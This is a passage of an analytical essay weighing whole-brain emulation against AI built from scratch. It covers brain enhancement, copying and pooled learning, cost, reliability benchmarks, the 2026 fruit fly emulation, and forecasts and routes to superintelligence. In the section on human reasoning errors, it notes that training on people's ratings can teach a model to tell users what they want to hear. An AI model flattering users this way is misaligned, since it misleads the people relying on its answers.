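Comparing human and chimpanzee brains gives some idea of what a larger change might do. According to *The Principle of Cortical Development and Evolution*, the human cortex has 16.3 billion neurons and a chimpanzee's has about 8 billion. As far as anyone knows, the neurons of both species work at similar speeds, so speed is unlikely to explain why only humans do physics.

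The basic design of the human cortex is also very similar to that of other great apes. Lancaster (2024) reports in *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* that it has the same layers, with the same types of cells in similar proportions. Other primates have versions of the areas that people use for language. The human cortex seems to contain more of the same repeating units, and its neurons have more and longer branches.

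This makes adding cortex look more promising than the weak correlation within our species does. If evolution got from an ape's abilities to ours largely by repeating a standard circuit, engineers might be able to go further by adding more copies of it. Most of the brain's synapses are in the cortex, so doubling the cortex would require up to twice as many chips, or about 40,000 instead of 20,000.

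But doubling the neurons may not have made the difference. A chimpanzee's cortex has nearly five times as many neurons as a macaque's, which has about 1.7 billion, and that larger jump did not produce science. Evolution also enlarged some parts of the brain more than others. *Morphological and anatomical variations in subcortical anatomy between humans and chimpanzees* (2026) finds that some structures beneath the cortex that support complex thought expanded in humans, while those involved in emotion changed less. Lancaster says researchers still have to work out which of the many differences caused our abilities. Language and culture also matter, since a person who grew up alone would not invent calculus.

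Children also grow up with their extra neurons, whereas an adult emulation would get them all at once. The new cortex would contain no memories or skills, and the emulation would have to learn to use it. Brains can do this to some extent. In people who are blind from an early age, the visual cortex helps them read Braille. It adapts much less in people who lose their sight as adults, so engineers might have to make the emulation's brain as flexible as a child's without erasing what it already knew.

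### A sense for computer code

The most ambitious proposals would give an emulation abilities that no human brain has. Sotala describes AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea for a "codic cortex", which would perceive computer code much as the visual cortex perceives objects.

When someone looks at a blue cup under a yellow lamp, different light reaches their eyes than it would in daylight, but they still see a blue cup because their visual cortex corrects for the lamp without deliberate thought. Programmers have no similar brain region for code. Suppose one program calculates the Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the previous two, by repeatedly calling itself, and another does it with a simple loop. A programmer has to read both and reason about them to see that they give the same answers. An emulation with a brain region for code, called a codic cortex, would see this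 at a glance.

A codic cortex would also need to notice differences between programs that produce the same result. To find the fortieth Fibonacci number, the simplest recursive version makes about 331 million calls, while a loop takes around 40 steps. No method can decide for every pair of programs whether they do the same thing, so a codic cortex would sometimes fail, as our vision does with optical illusions.

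Sotala argues that specialised parts like this could eventually make a digital mind better than people in any field, even on hardware no faster than a brain. To show how much better methods can achieve, he cites a standard production-planning problem that computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for the remaining factor of 43,000. However, a planning problem is precisely defined, so it is easy to tell when a new method is better. Nobody knows whether human thought has as much room for improvement.

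Engineers might build a codic cortex by training an artificial neural network on code and connecting it to the emulation's brain. Cochlear implants, which convert sound into electrical signals and send them to the hearing nerve, show that adults can learn to use an artificial input. Most people who lose their hearing as adults can understand speech again within months of getting one. But adults who were born deaf usually benefit much less, because their brains never learned to process sound. An emulation would be in a similar position, since no human brain has learned to perceive code.

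### Copying without a recipe

An AI lab that has trained one model can usually make a better one by improving the algorithm or training for longer. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls a method of creating intelligence "extendible" if it can easily be improved to produce more intelligent systems. He says ordinary reproduction is not extendible, because parents can't have more intelligent children by getting better at conceiving them.

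Correcting errors in a poor copy of Einstein's brain might improve it, but even a perfect copy would only be as clever as Einstein. Chalmers does not count extra speed as extra intelligence, so in his view emulation alone would not produce a mind more intelligent than the most intelligent person.

He thinks emulations could still help find an extendible method. Fast emulations could do research on AI, or engineers could study them to learn how brains think and then modify them. Trial and error on copies might become extendible if the improved copies were better at choosing what to try next.

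How much an emulation could improve would depend on how much each improvement helped with the next. If ten rounds each made the emulation 10 percent more intelligent, on some suitable scale, it would end up about 2.6 times as intelligent as it began. Chalmers also considers a case where a 10 percent gain leads to only a 5 percent gain in the next round, then 2.5 percent, and so on. The total gain would then never exceed about 21 percent, however many rounds followed.

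The search could also get stuck at a design that any small change would make worse, even if a completely different design would be much better. Chalmers sees little reason to think that the human brain has such a design. But he suspects that the brain's basic design limits how far anyone can improve it, and that systems not based on brains would eventually overtake brain-based ones.

### Damage from large changes

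A more immediate danger is that a major change would leave an emulation cleverer in some ways but unstable or unable to think clearly. Even small chemical changes can have large effects on a person. Benzodiazepines, a common group of sedatives, make it harder to form new memories, and some antidepressants change how people respond to emotion. Making someone far more intelligent would probably require much bigger changes.

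Brains are less fragile in other ways. Some people can still think and speak after losing a large amount of brain tissue to injury or surgery, so adding neurons might be safer than changing the chemistry that controls how existing ones learn. But the new neurons would be useful only if the emulation learned to work with them, so engineers might have to change that chemistry too.

Engineers could save the emulation before every change and restore it if something went wrong, but they might not notice the damage in time. The emulation could be a poor judge of its own condition, like a drunk person who feels able to drive. A small change in how it learned might also do no harm for months and then alter its beliefs and personality over decades.

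These dangers are a stronger argument against sudden redesign than against gradual improvement. Very intelligent people are not usually unstable, so it should be possible to raise an average emulation's intelligence at least part of the way to the top of the human range without making it unstable, but there are no healthy examples to copy beyond that range.

### When an emulation stops being one

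Suppose engineers replace one percent of an emulation each month with better AI components. After a hundred months, none of the original brain's design is left, but the system remembers its childhood and feels like the same person. Chalmers thinks it is reasonable to say that the person survives a complete redesign if each stage is psychologically similar enough to the one before.

An emulation changed to think better would no longer be an emulation, because it would not think as the original brain did. It would be an AI that began as a copy of a human brain. Whether the person survives the change matters a great deal to them and their friends, but their survival would not make the system's abilities human.

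Smaller changes are harder to classify. An emulation given a simulated dose of caffeine is still an enhanced human, because the original person could have reached the same state by drinking coffee. An emulation with twice as much cortex is a borderline case, since it has the same kind of brain as us but might differ from us as much as we do from chimpanzees. The classification of an emulation with a codic cortex depends on which part solves the problem. If the new part solves it and the human part only reports the answer, the emulation is little more than a person with a very good AI assistant.

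*Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?*, a forum discussion, opens with a guess that emulations would quickly turn themselves into something other than human. Shulman warns that competition could also force most emulations to adopt a change that makes them more productive, even if it makes them more likely to go insane.

Engineers could find out how much a redesign contributed by keeping an unaltered copy of the emulation. After the redesigned emulation solved a problem, they could give the same problem to the original, with as much speed and storage as it wanted and a thousand subjective years to work. If the original also solved it, the redesign had only saved time. If many copies of the original failed, speed and memory were probably not enough. The redesigned emulation might still match a superintelligence, but only because it had become a different kind of mind.

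## What advantages would an AI built from scratch keep?

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages that AI, as a digital mind, has over living people, and all six grow as computers improve. An emulation would also run on a computer, so it would share some of these advantages almost fully and others only in part.

| Advantage | How much of it an emulation would share |
|---|---|
| Faster thinking | Most of it, as far as its hardware allows |
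| Moving to another computer | All of it |
| Exact copies and backups | All of it |
| Faster input and output | Only as much as the whole mind speeds up |
| Larger working memory and better memorisation | Files are easy to add, but holding more in mind requires changes to the brain |
| Sharing what many copies learn | Copies start with the same memories but can't easily combine new ones |

Extra chips could let an AI built from scratch follow more lines of thought at once, whereas they would only make an emulation run faster. Engineers could pause either kind of mind for a centuries-long space journey and restart it on arrival, or restore it from a backup after an accident.

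### Ten bits a second

People take in and produce information slowly. Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. For example, a very good typist types 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives about 10 bits a second.

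The figure is similar when people only have to look. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without seeing it. One record holder took about 5.5 seconds to memorise which of roughly 2<sup>65</sup> arrangements the cube was in, a rate of 12 bits a second. Zheng and Meister list rates between 5 and 50 bits a second for most of the other activities, from memorising digits to reading.

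The colour-sensitive cells of a single eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second, and nobody knows why so little of this affects what people do. Engineers probably could not avoid this bottleneck by feeding data straight into an emulation's simulated neurons. Caltech's *Thinking Slowly*, a summary of the research, suggests that a person connected directly to a computer would still communicate at about 10 bits a second.

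Speeding up an emulation raises the rate at which it takes in data, as measured in outside time. The table's figures are based on the assumption that the emulation reads at 28 bits a second, the low end of Zheng and Meister's range for reading, and takes in other data at 10 bits a second without breaks.

| Speed-up factor | Information rate | Time to read a 100,000-word book | Time to take in a gigabyte of data |
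|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 bits per second | 5 hours | 25 years |
| 5 | 50 bits per second | 1 hour | 5 years |
| 1,000 | 10,000 bits per second | 18 seconds | 9 days |

Genewein and colleagues note that today's language models can take in several books in seconds. An emulation running at a thousand times human speed would come close, but one running at five times human speed would be much slower.

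Even the fast emulation would experience the nine days as 25 years. In practice, it would read a program's summary of the data, as scientists do now. But such a summary leaves out anything the programmer didn't think to look for. An AI that processed all the data itself might notice a pattern nobody had expected.

*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the 10-bit figure includes only information that changes the outcome of a task, such as which key a typist presses but not how hard. It therefore doesn't measure how much thinking a person does. A chess player with 30 legal moves conveys less than five bits by choosing one, even after half an hour of thought.

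A narrow communication channel might even help. Genewein and colleagues describe the computer scientist Neil Lawrence's argument that people form deep, general ideas about the world because they can exchange so little information. A machine that can transmit everything may need such ideas less and so never develop them. Models trained on human writing do seem to pick up many human concepts, though Genewein and colleagues are unsure whether that is enough.

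### Pooling what copies learn

A thousand identical AI models can each learn from a different book and all end up knowing what was in all thousand. For example, two copies studying different books start with the same billions of adjustable numbers, and each learns by changing those numbers.

1. Each copy predicts the next word in its own book and compares the prediction with the actual word.
2. For every adjustable number, each copy calculates a small change that would have made its prediction better.
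3. The computers average the two sets of changes. If one book calls for raising a certain number by 0.04 and the other for raising it by 0.02, both copies raise it by 0.03.
4. The copies are still identical, so they can move on to the next words and repeat the process.

At each step, the result is the same as if one model had studied both passages together. Developers already train large models this way, with many copies working in parallel.

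The method works because the copies are identical whenever they combine their changes. If two networks learn separately from different starting points, the number in a given position can have a different function in each. One network might use its first unit to detect cats and its second to detect dogs, while the other does the reverse. Averaging the networks would produce two units that respond equally to cats and dogs, so the combined network could not tell them apart. Averaging sometimes works for models that started out identical and trained separately only briefly, probably because most of their parts still have the same functions.

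Two fresh copies of an emulation would also start out identical. Suppose one then learns French, which strengthens a certain synapse from 0.5 to 0.9, and the other learns chess, which weakens the same synapse to 0.1. Averaging the copies would return the synapse to 0.5, so the merged brain would keep neither change there. Copies of an AI model can have conflicts like this too, but their changes are combined after every small training step, and the next step can correct a compromise that works badly for both.

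Engineers could try to combine the changes in two emulations every second, but they have no particular reason to expect this to work. The changes made to a model in training are all calculated to improve the same score, so averaging them makes sense. A synapse changes according to the activity and chemistry around it, and nobody knows whether averaging two brains' changes would preserve what either had learned. Brains also grow new connections and prune old ones, so after a few months apart, one emulation would have synapses with no counterpart in the other.

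Sotala suggests that digital minds might share skills as self-contained modules, or join together and exchange thoughts directly. He notes that sharing modules would work only to the extent that skills can be separated from the rest of the mind. Someone's French probably can't be separated this way, because it relies on their hearing, memory and first language.

Emulations could still teach each other, but slowly. Zheng and Meister estimate that listening to English conveys about 13 bits a second, so an hour's lesson would carry about 47,000 bits, or six kilobytes. An emulation could also watch recordings of what its copies had done, but if a thousand copies each worked for a year, watching everything would take a thousand subjective years.

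AI models that are no longer identical can train on each other's recordings, and many computers can share the work. But records of someone else's decisions can mislead a learner about what those decisions caused. Suppose a doctor gives a strong drug only to patients who look very ill, but the records don't mention how they looked. A model trained on those records might attribute deaths from the illness to the drug.

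### Human errors of reasoning

A faithful emulation would make the same kinds of mistakes as the original person. Sotala argues that a mind not prone to these mistakes would reason more reliably than people do and could exploit their errors.

Some mistakes come from mental shortcuts. When asked how much a company will grow over the next five years, people tend to answer an easier question, how fast it has grown so far. Extra time lets them look for reasons the growth might end, but they first have to suspect that their answer is wrong. A fast emulation might be just as satisfied with its first answer as the original person was.

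More intelligent people are less prone to overconfidence and to hindsight bias, the tendency to believe after an event that one had expected it. Sotala takes this as evidence that limited computing capacity causes some human biases. However, running the same brain faster would not necessarily remove them.

Motivated reasoning may be even harder to fix with speed. Sotala describes one theory that people evolved to hold beliefs that help them socially, whether or not they are true. A scientist who has built a career on a theory may look for reasons to keep believing it, and a thousand extra years would give them time to find many more.

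People also tend to assume that other minds work like their own, even when researchers tell them not to. An emulation might make the same mistake and badly misread an AI it was negotiating with. The AI could misread the emulation too, but it would probably have learned about people from an enormous amount of human writing.

Language models learn from human writing and pick up many human errors, so Sotala's 2012 suggestion that an AI might lack human biases from the start now looks too optimistic. Training on people's ratings can also teach a model to tell users what they want to hear. But developers can test a model on thousands of questions and retrain it to reduce a bias. Engineers could try to edit biases out of an emulation, but it would then no longer be a faithful copy.

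### Thousands of models for the price of one emulation

An AI built from scratch would probably also need far fewer chips than an emulation. One copy of a leading model needs perhaps 8 to 16 H100 chips, so the 20,000 chips that run one emulation could run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of the model.

This comparison depends on several uncertain numbers. If an emulation needed 10,000 chips, the low end would fall to 625 copies, and if it needed 40,000, the high end would rise to 5,000. If future models need 100 chips each, the 20,000 chips would run only 200 of them. An emulation at five times human speed also does five hours of thinking per hour, so it would be fairer to compare each of those five hours with 250 to 500 copies of today's models. But one copy of a model can usually serve many users at once, which further reduces the number of chips the AI needs for the same work.

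The cost gap is also large for a single piece of work. A 2,000-word memo is about 3,000 tokens, which a model would generate for 3 to 9 cents at $10 to $30 per million tokens. Generating 100,000 reasoning tokens first would add $1 to $3. An emulation that took four subjective hours to write the memo would cost $32,000.

The most important assumption is that an emulation has to reproduce neurons in detail. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second would probably be enough to do the same tasks as a brain. Simulating the detailed neurons alone takes about 300 times that. Most of the computation may therefore go into copying the biology, and an emulation could need much less if engineers found out which details they could leave out without changing the person.

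The comparison also holds only if a copy of the model can do the job. If it can't, 2,500 copies may not help, and an expensive emulation that succeeds would be better value.

### Learning from little data

People learn from far less text than language models do. Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million words by age 20. Developers train large models on more than ten trillion, over 40,000 times as many. An emulation would keep this ability, which could help in fields with little data, such as the study of a disease with only 30 known patients.

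People also learn through their senses, so counting words may exaggerate the difference. But at Zheng and Meister's estimate of 10 bits a second, a person would take in only about half a gigabyte in 20 years of 16-hour days. Some learning is unconscious, but Zheng and Meister argue that this may not add much information. In one experiment, kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, which changed the wiring of their visual cortex. Learning that edges nearly always fall within a 40-degree range, rather than anywhere in 180 degrees, amounts to only about two bits.

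Humans may learn quickly partly because evolution prepared the brain in advance. An emulation would inherit this preparation, wherever it came from. A trained AI model has a similar head start on new tasks, so the amount of data used in its original training is a poor guide to how quickly it learns something new.

### Reliability and eyesight

AI models can solve very hard problems and still make mistakes that almost no person would. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, grouped into families of four similar questions. One question shows a picture of several coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them.

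The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to get all four tries within a family right, their average fell to 86 percent. Random mistakes would account for most of this drop, since a model that is right 97 percent of the time would get four in a row right only 89 percent of the time. The top models also solved every family at least once in four tries, so they seem to make occasional slips rather than lack an ability completely.

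These results exaggerate how often models fail at everyday tasks, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions partly for how surprising a failure would be. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* also reports that leading models had improved significantly over the previous six months.

Reliability is a bigger problem in longer professional tasks. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) gave models the same auditing tasks eight times. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 69 percent of individual runs but passed all eight on only 44 percent of the tasks. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 44 percent and 13 percent. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) tested programs for engineering simulations. Claude Opus 5 solved 96.5 percent of the tasks at least once in three tries, but only 77.1 percent all three times.

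Opus 5.5 consistently passed 44 percent of the auditing tasks over eight runs, failed 13 percent every time, and had mixed results on the other 43 percent, so it passed 87 percent at least once. Repeated attempts would help on the tasks with mixed results if someone can check the work, and a model is cheap enough to run eight times. An emulation might do better on the first attempt, but human auditors make mistakes too, and a fair comparison would require giving people the same tasks several times.

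Eyesight may be a more lasting advantage for emulations. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers in Kelly and colleagues' test. Extra reasoning helped the models much less on visual questions than on questions about text and symbols, probably because a model that misreads a picture then reasons from the wrong facts. An emulation would inherit a visual system that evolved over hundreds of millions of years. But AI developers can improve a model's vision without copying a brain, so this advantage could shrink too.

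### Human motives

An emulation would start with the values and attachments of the person it came from, so people who had known that person for decades would have some idea of how it would behave. Sotala warns that an AI might have goals very different from ours, and that human preferences are too complicated to write down easily.

Knowledge of human motives would be less useful if the emulation lived for centuries, had thousands of copies or gained far more power than the original person had. Those motives also include selfishness, jealousy and a desire for status. Sotala suggests that designers could build AI systems without self-interest.

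Human motives could help an emulation with tasks that depend on what people care about, such as writing a novel or mediating a family dispute. Language models have learned a great deal about human concerns from human writing but have not lived with those concerns, and it is unclear how much that affects the quality of their work. For most scientific and technical problems, human motives would affect an emulation's choices more than its abilities.

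### Differences of degree and of kind

A difference between two minds is one of degree if more speed, storage or copies would remove it. Differences in cost and reading speed are of this kind, because better hardware would shrink them. AI models' unreliability also looks like a difference of degree, because developers have been reducing it without copying how people think.

An AI built from scratch may keep a qualitative advantage in pooled learning, which combines the experience of many copies. A sufficiently fast emulation could instead live a thousand careers one after another, but it would need to run a thousand times faster than each copy to finish as soon as they did, and its memory might fill up long before the last career.

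A larger working memory may be another advantage, because running an emulation faster or copying it probably wouldn't enlarge its working memory. Developers could try to design an AI with a larger one from the start and discard the design if it failed, while engineers working on an emulation would have to change a brain that already depended on a working memory of about four items.

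## Which kinds of advanced AI does this make most plausible?

Forecasts of advanced AI can address which kinds of mind are possible or which kind people will build first. Brain emulation is useful evidence about what is possible, even if nobody ever copies a human brain, but it is much less likely to be the first kind built.

### A lower limit on what machines could do

Chalmers uses emulation to argue that human-level AI is possible. He reasons that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to emulate it. An emulation would behave much as the original person did, so it would be a human-level AI. He measures intelligence only by behaviour here, so the argument works whether or not the emulation is conscious.

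Engineers can copy software and run it on faster hardware, so if they can emulate one brilliant physicist, they can also run thousands of copies of her at several times human speed. The most capable machine that people could build must be at least as capable as that team, and might be far more capable. This lower limit depends on the hardware, since matching the hours of ten thousand experts could take 400 million of today's chips.

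Roger Penrose would reject the argument, because he thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no computer can carry out. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build a machine that uses the same processes. That might make human-level AI possible, but not the team of copies. No physical process can exactly copy an unknown quantum state, so a mind that depended on one might exist only once. However, few neuroscientists think the brain works this way.

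Chalmers also argues that because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, people should be able to produce it deliberately. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (2014), a guide to part of Bostrom's book, mentions a weakness in this kind of argument. Only beings who evolved intelligence can ask how it happened, so our existence doesn't show that it was likely, and it could have been extremely unlikely. The emulation argument avoids this problem because it starts from a brain that evolution already produced.

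### Speed explosions and intelligence explosions

If faster minds can design faster computers, the team might soon get faster. In such a speed explosion, each generation of digital researchers designs the next one sooner. Chalmers traces the idea to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff.

The statistician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965. A machine that is better than people at designing machines would design a better one, which would design a better one still. Each generation has to think better than the one before, unlike in a speed explosion, where every generation could consist of the same people with the same talents.

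Speed and intelligence could each increase without the other, but Chalmers also considers both increasing together. If each generation of machines were twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent than the last, ten generations would make them 1,024 times as fast but only about 2.6 times as intelligent.

Emulations could start a speed explosion without anyone understanding how the brain produces thought. But even if chip-making and signal delays didn't limit the speedup, the result would only be a very fast human mind.

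An intelligence explosion also requires that gains in intelligence lead to gains at least as large in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the "proportionality thesis". He adds that an explosion in one ability would improve others only if they are related to it. For example, machines that kept getting better at programming would probably get better at science too, but they might not become wiser.

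### Strong but limited, or beyond comprehension

Emulation gives good support to forecasts of a strong but limited superintelligence. It could outperform any human organisation through numbers and speed alone. Genewein and colleagues imagine millions or billions of human-level AI systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today's. They find it hard to argue that the group would not be superintelligent, even though no single system would exceed human level.

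Even so, it could not do everything. Genewein and colleagues point out that measurements are never perfectly precise, which limits how well any mind can predict something like the weather. Making things takes time and energy, and some problems may have no efficient solution. But they warn that general limits like these rarely settle whether a particular achievement, such as a cure for ageing, is possible.

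Forecasts of a superintelligence beyond human comprehension need different evidence. Chalmers defines superintelligence as a mind at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. A team of fast emulations might not meet this standard, because he does not count speed as intelligence.

That doesn't rule out such a mind. A lower limit doesn't tell us how much higher machines could go, and Chalmers sees little reason to think that humans are close to the maximum. But someone who predicts an incomprehensible superintelligence has to show that better designs exist and that people or machines will find them. The best evidence so far comes from mathematical proofs produced by AI, but people have understood and simplified some of those within weeks.

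A forecaster should be more confident that machines will reach the level of many fast humans than that they will go far beyond it, because any system that went far beyond that level would also have reached it.

### The simulated fruit fly

Even the lower-limit argument is no guide to when anyone will emulate a brain. The fruit fly is the best test so far. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of a whole fly brain in *Nature*. According to Mineault, they gave every neuron the same settings and set the strength of each connection by multiplying its synapse count by a single number, which they found by trial and error.

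When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons take part in feeding. This was impressive for such a simple model, but Asimov Press notes that the researchers had silenced most of the virtual brain to keep it from interfering.

In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems, where Shiu is a senior scientist, connected this model to a simulated body. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* describes a video in which the simulated fly stretches its legs, rubs its front feet together and drinks from a bowl. Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross called the system the first whole-brain emulation with a body to produce several behaviours. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company plans to emulate a mouse within two years.

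Many people took the video to mean that Eon had uploaded a fly. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a critical article, asked how the brain model controlled the body without a model of the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. It also asked whether the brain model showed known signs of working memory, such as the patch of activity that tracks which way a fly is facing. Eon had released no data or written account with the video.

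Some of the criticism came from people who want emulation to succeed. In Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation and an adviser to Eon, says he advised the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Carboncopies' *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* warns of "science by press release" and calls for agreed standards of success.

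A few days later, Eon Systems published a more cautious technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). It described the fly as a work in progress and a first step towards showing how a brain model could control a body.

The most important thing the simulated fly lacks is plasticity. As Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) points out, it can't form a memory. Its neurons are also too simple to meet the minimum standard that Zanichelli and colleagues propose, which requires neurons with separate compartments and interacting systems of chemicals that change how neurons respond.

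### The map of the male fly

A map published on 3 September 2026 supplies one of the missing parts, the nerve cord, which is the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* reports that the map includes more than 166,000 neurons in the brain and nerve cord. The earlier female map that Shiu's team used covered only the brain. Researchers can now connect a brain model to a simulated body through the fly's own wiring.

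Within days, people on social media were showing the new fly playing video games. Mineault looked at the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most did not show the fly's brain turning what it sensed into movement. One developer said his fly had learned a single track of the rhythm game *Beat Saber* and could not play others. Other projects had added a separate trained network that could account for most of the fly's play.

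A wiring map also omits much of what a simulation needs. It records how many synapses connect two neurons, but not exactly how strong each synapse is or how long its signals take. Shiu's results suggest that this matters less than expected for a fly's feeding circuit. But Mineault notes that brains vary little from fly to fly and that their wiring determines much of what they do, whereas learning shapes much more of what a mammal's cortex does. Rough guesses at synapse strengths may be enough to make a simulated fly feed, but a human emulation that relied on them could lose most of what makes the person who they are.

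### From a fly to a person

Even a small brain can be hard to emulate. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and scientists have had a map of its wiring since 1986. Yet Asimov Press reports that nobody has recorded more than about half of its neurons at once, partly because the worm's head moves too much. Without fuller recordings, researchers can't tell whether a model's neurons behave correctly.

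For larger brains, even the maps are far from complete. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest detailed map of mouse brain tissue covers a cubic millimetre, about 0.2 percent of the brain. The largest human sample is about the same size and contains some 16,000 neurons, but people have fully checked the tracing of only 104 of them.

The cost of mapping has fallen quickly. The original worm map cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron, while recent work on young zebrafish cost about $100. At $100 each, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion to map. Asimov Press estimates that newer methods could map a whole mouse brain for $100 million, or about $1.40 per neuron. At that price, a human brain would cost around $120 billion. Mass-producing the microscopes could reduce this much further, since those needed for a one-year scan might cost only $1–2 billion.

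Learning may be the hardest part to reproduce. The strength of a synapse changes over minutes or hours, and connections grow or disappear over days or weeks. The methods that map every synapse destroy the tissue, so researchers can't image the same brain before and after it learns something. They have rules describing how synapses change in laboratory experiments, but nobody knows whether those rules would keep a simulated person thinking normally for a year.

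The field is also tiny. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation.

### When emulation might arrive

Sandberg and Bostrom concluded in their 2008 roadmap that emulating a human brain should be possible before the middle of this century, if models of neurons' electrical behaviour were detailed enough. They expected emulations of simple mammals one or two decades earlier.

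In the Asimov Press essay, Max Schons gives a similar date based on more recent evidence. If researchers succeed in emulating a brain of under a million neurons, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He adds that the human emulation could easily take 20 to 50 years longer, until the late 2060s to the late 2090s.

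Schons expects AI to speed up parts of this work enormously, but not the whole process. Much of it involves handling biological tissue, and chemical reactions take the same time however clever the researchers are. Suppose an AGI could do all the analysis and planning instantly. The remaining steps might take roughly this long:

- Working out how neurons change as they learn would take 3 to 12 months, because each batch of laboratory-grown neurons needs 1 to 3 months to mature.
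- Scanning and emulating a mouse to test the method would take 2 to 4 months.
- Preparing and scanning a human brain would take another 2 to 4 months.

These steps depend on each other, so the total is 7 to 20 months even if every test succeeds. A three-month scan would also need around 64,000 microscopes, far more than anyone has built. So emulation would probably arrive at least a year after AGI.

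### How AI forecasts compare

Most forecasts put advanced AI well before the late 2040s. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. The researcher Ege Erdil was more cautious in a debate that same month, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. He gave a median date of 2040 for full automation and about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

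*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey from the year before.

| Forecast | What it predicts | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
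| Erdil | Full automation | 2040 (median) |
| 2023 survey | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 (median) |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Human brain emulation | Before 2050 |
| Schons | Human brain emulation | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later |

The survey's forecast is close to Schons's date for emulation, but its respondents answered before most of the recent progress in AI. Sarma and colleagues also note that rewording a survey question can move the answers by 10 to 15 years. More importantly, all three AI forecasts are for systems far more capable than a typical person, so AGI, which only has to match one, should arrive even earlier, if it has not already. Emulation would come first only if AI progress slowed sharply and brain research met an optimistic schedule.

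Arriving late would make it harder for emulations to compete. Genewein and colleagues estimate that hardware gets about 1.5 times cheaper each year, and that hardware and better algorithms together cut the cost of running a fixed AI workload at least fourfold each year. If both trends lasted ten years, the AI workload would become about a million times cheaper to run. An emulation would become only about 58 times cheaper unless engineers also found better ways to simulate neurons.

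### Hanson's case for emulations first

In 1994, it was reasonable to expect the opposite order. Hanson compared emulation to moving a program from one kind of computer to another, which a programmer can do without understanding how the program works, as long as they understand the language it was written in. Similarly, engineers could copy a brain if they understood its neurons, even if they didn't know how the whole brain produced thought. Someone writing a human-level AI would need to understand much more.

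In *The Age of Em*, Hanson still expected emulations to come first. He had asked experienced AI researchers how far their specialties had moved towards human-level ability over the previous 20 years. Most said 5 to 10 percent of the way, which implied that going the whole way would take two to four centuries at that rate.

This estimate assumed that progress would stay slow, but it sped up. In comparing emulation to moving a program, Hanson also overlooked a way to build AI without understanding intelligence. Developers train language models instead of writing their abilities by hand, and often can't explain how the models do what they have learned. Emulation still requires a good enough model of how neurons behave and learn, which Hanson thought would be manageable.

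He still takes emulation seriously. He was advising Eon when it released its fly video, though he reposted Hayworth's criticism of the claim.

AI researchers disagreed about emulation long before the recent progress. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* describes a survey by Bostrom and Vincent Müller that asked which kinds of research might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, allowing more than one answer. Forty-six percent of respondents at AGI conferences chose whole brain emulation, but none of the respondents from the 100 most cited AI researchers did.

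People at those conferences had chosen to attend events about human-level AI, so they may have been unusually open to ambitious ideas. The most cited researchers had mostly built their careers on other methods and may have been too quick to dismiss emulation. The survey also measured which approaches people expected to contribute, not which they expected to come first. Even so, the most cited group was closer to what has happened, since today's leading models are not copies of brains.

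### DeepMind's four routes to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues discuss four ways that AI could go from AGI to superintelligence, and none of them is brain emulation.

- Developers could keep scaling up, with more computing power, larger models and more data.
- Researchers could find a fundamentally different method, perhaps one that learns from much less data.
- Many AGI systems could work together as something like a company or a market, and be far more capable as a group than any one of them.
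- AI systems could improve AI research itself, so that each generation helps build a better one.

AI development can follow these routes at the same time, and progress on one can help with the others. For example, a large group of AI systems could do AI research and discover a method that makes further scaling cheaper.

Two of the routes offer the main attractions of emulations. Running huge numbers of AGI systems at high speed is a form of scaling, and organising them into a group is the third route. The lower-limit argument is therefore also relevant to AI built from scratch. If thousands of fast human minds could outperform any existing organisation, thousands of trained systems with similar abilities probably could too, and developers would not have to scan a brain to build them.

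Genewein and colleagues are unsure how far any route will lead. High-quality human text may run out this decade, and AI research may slow if people can't check its results quickly enough. They also say that even a superintelligence might not be able to upload human brains. Emulation may therefore arrive long after superintelligence, or never.

### What would reverse the order

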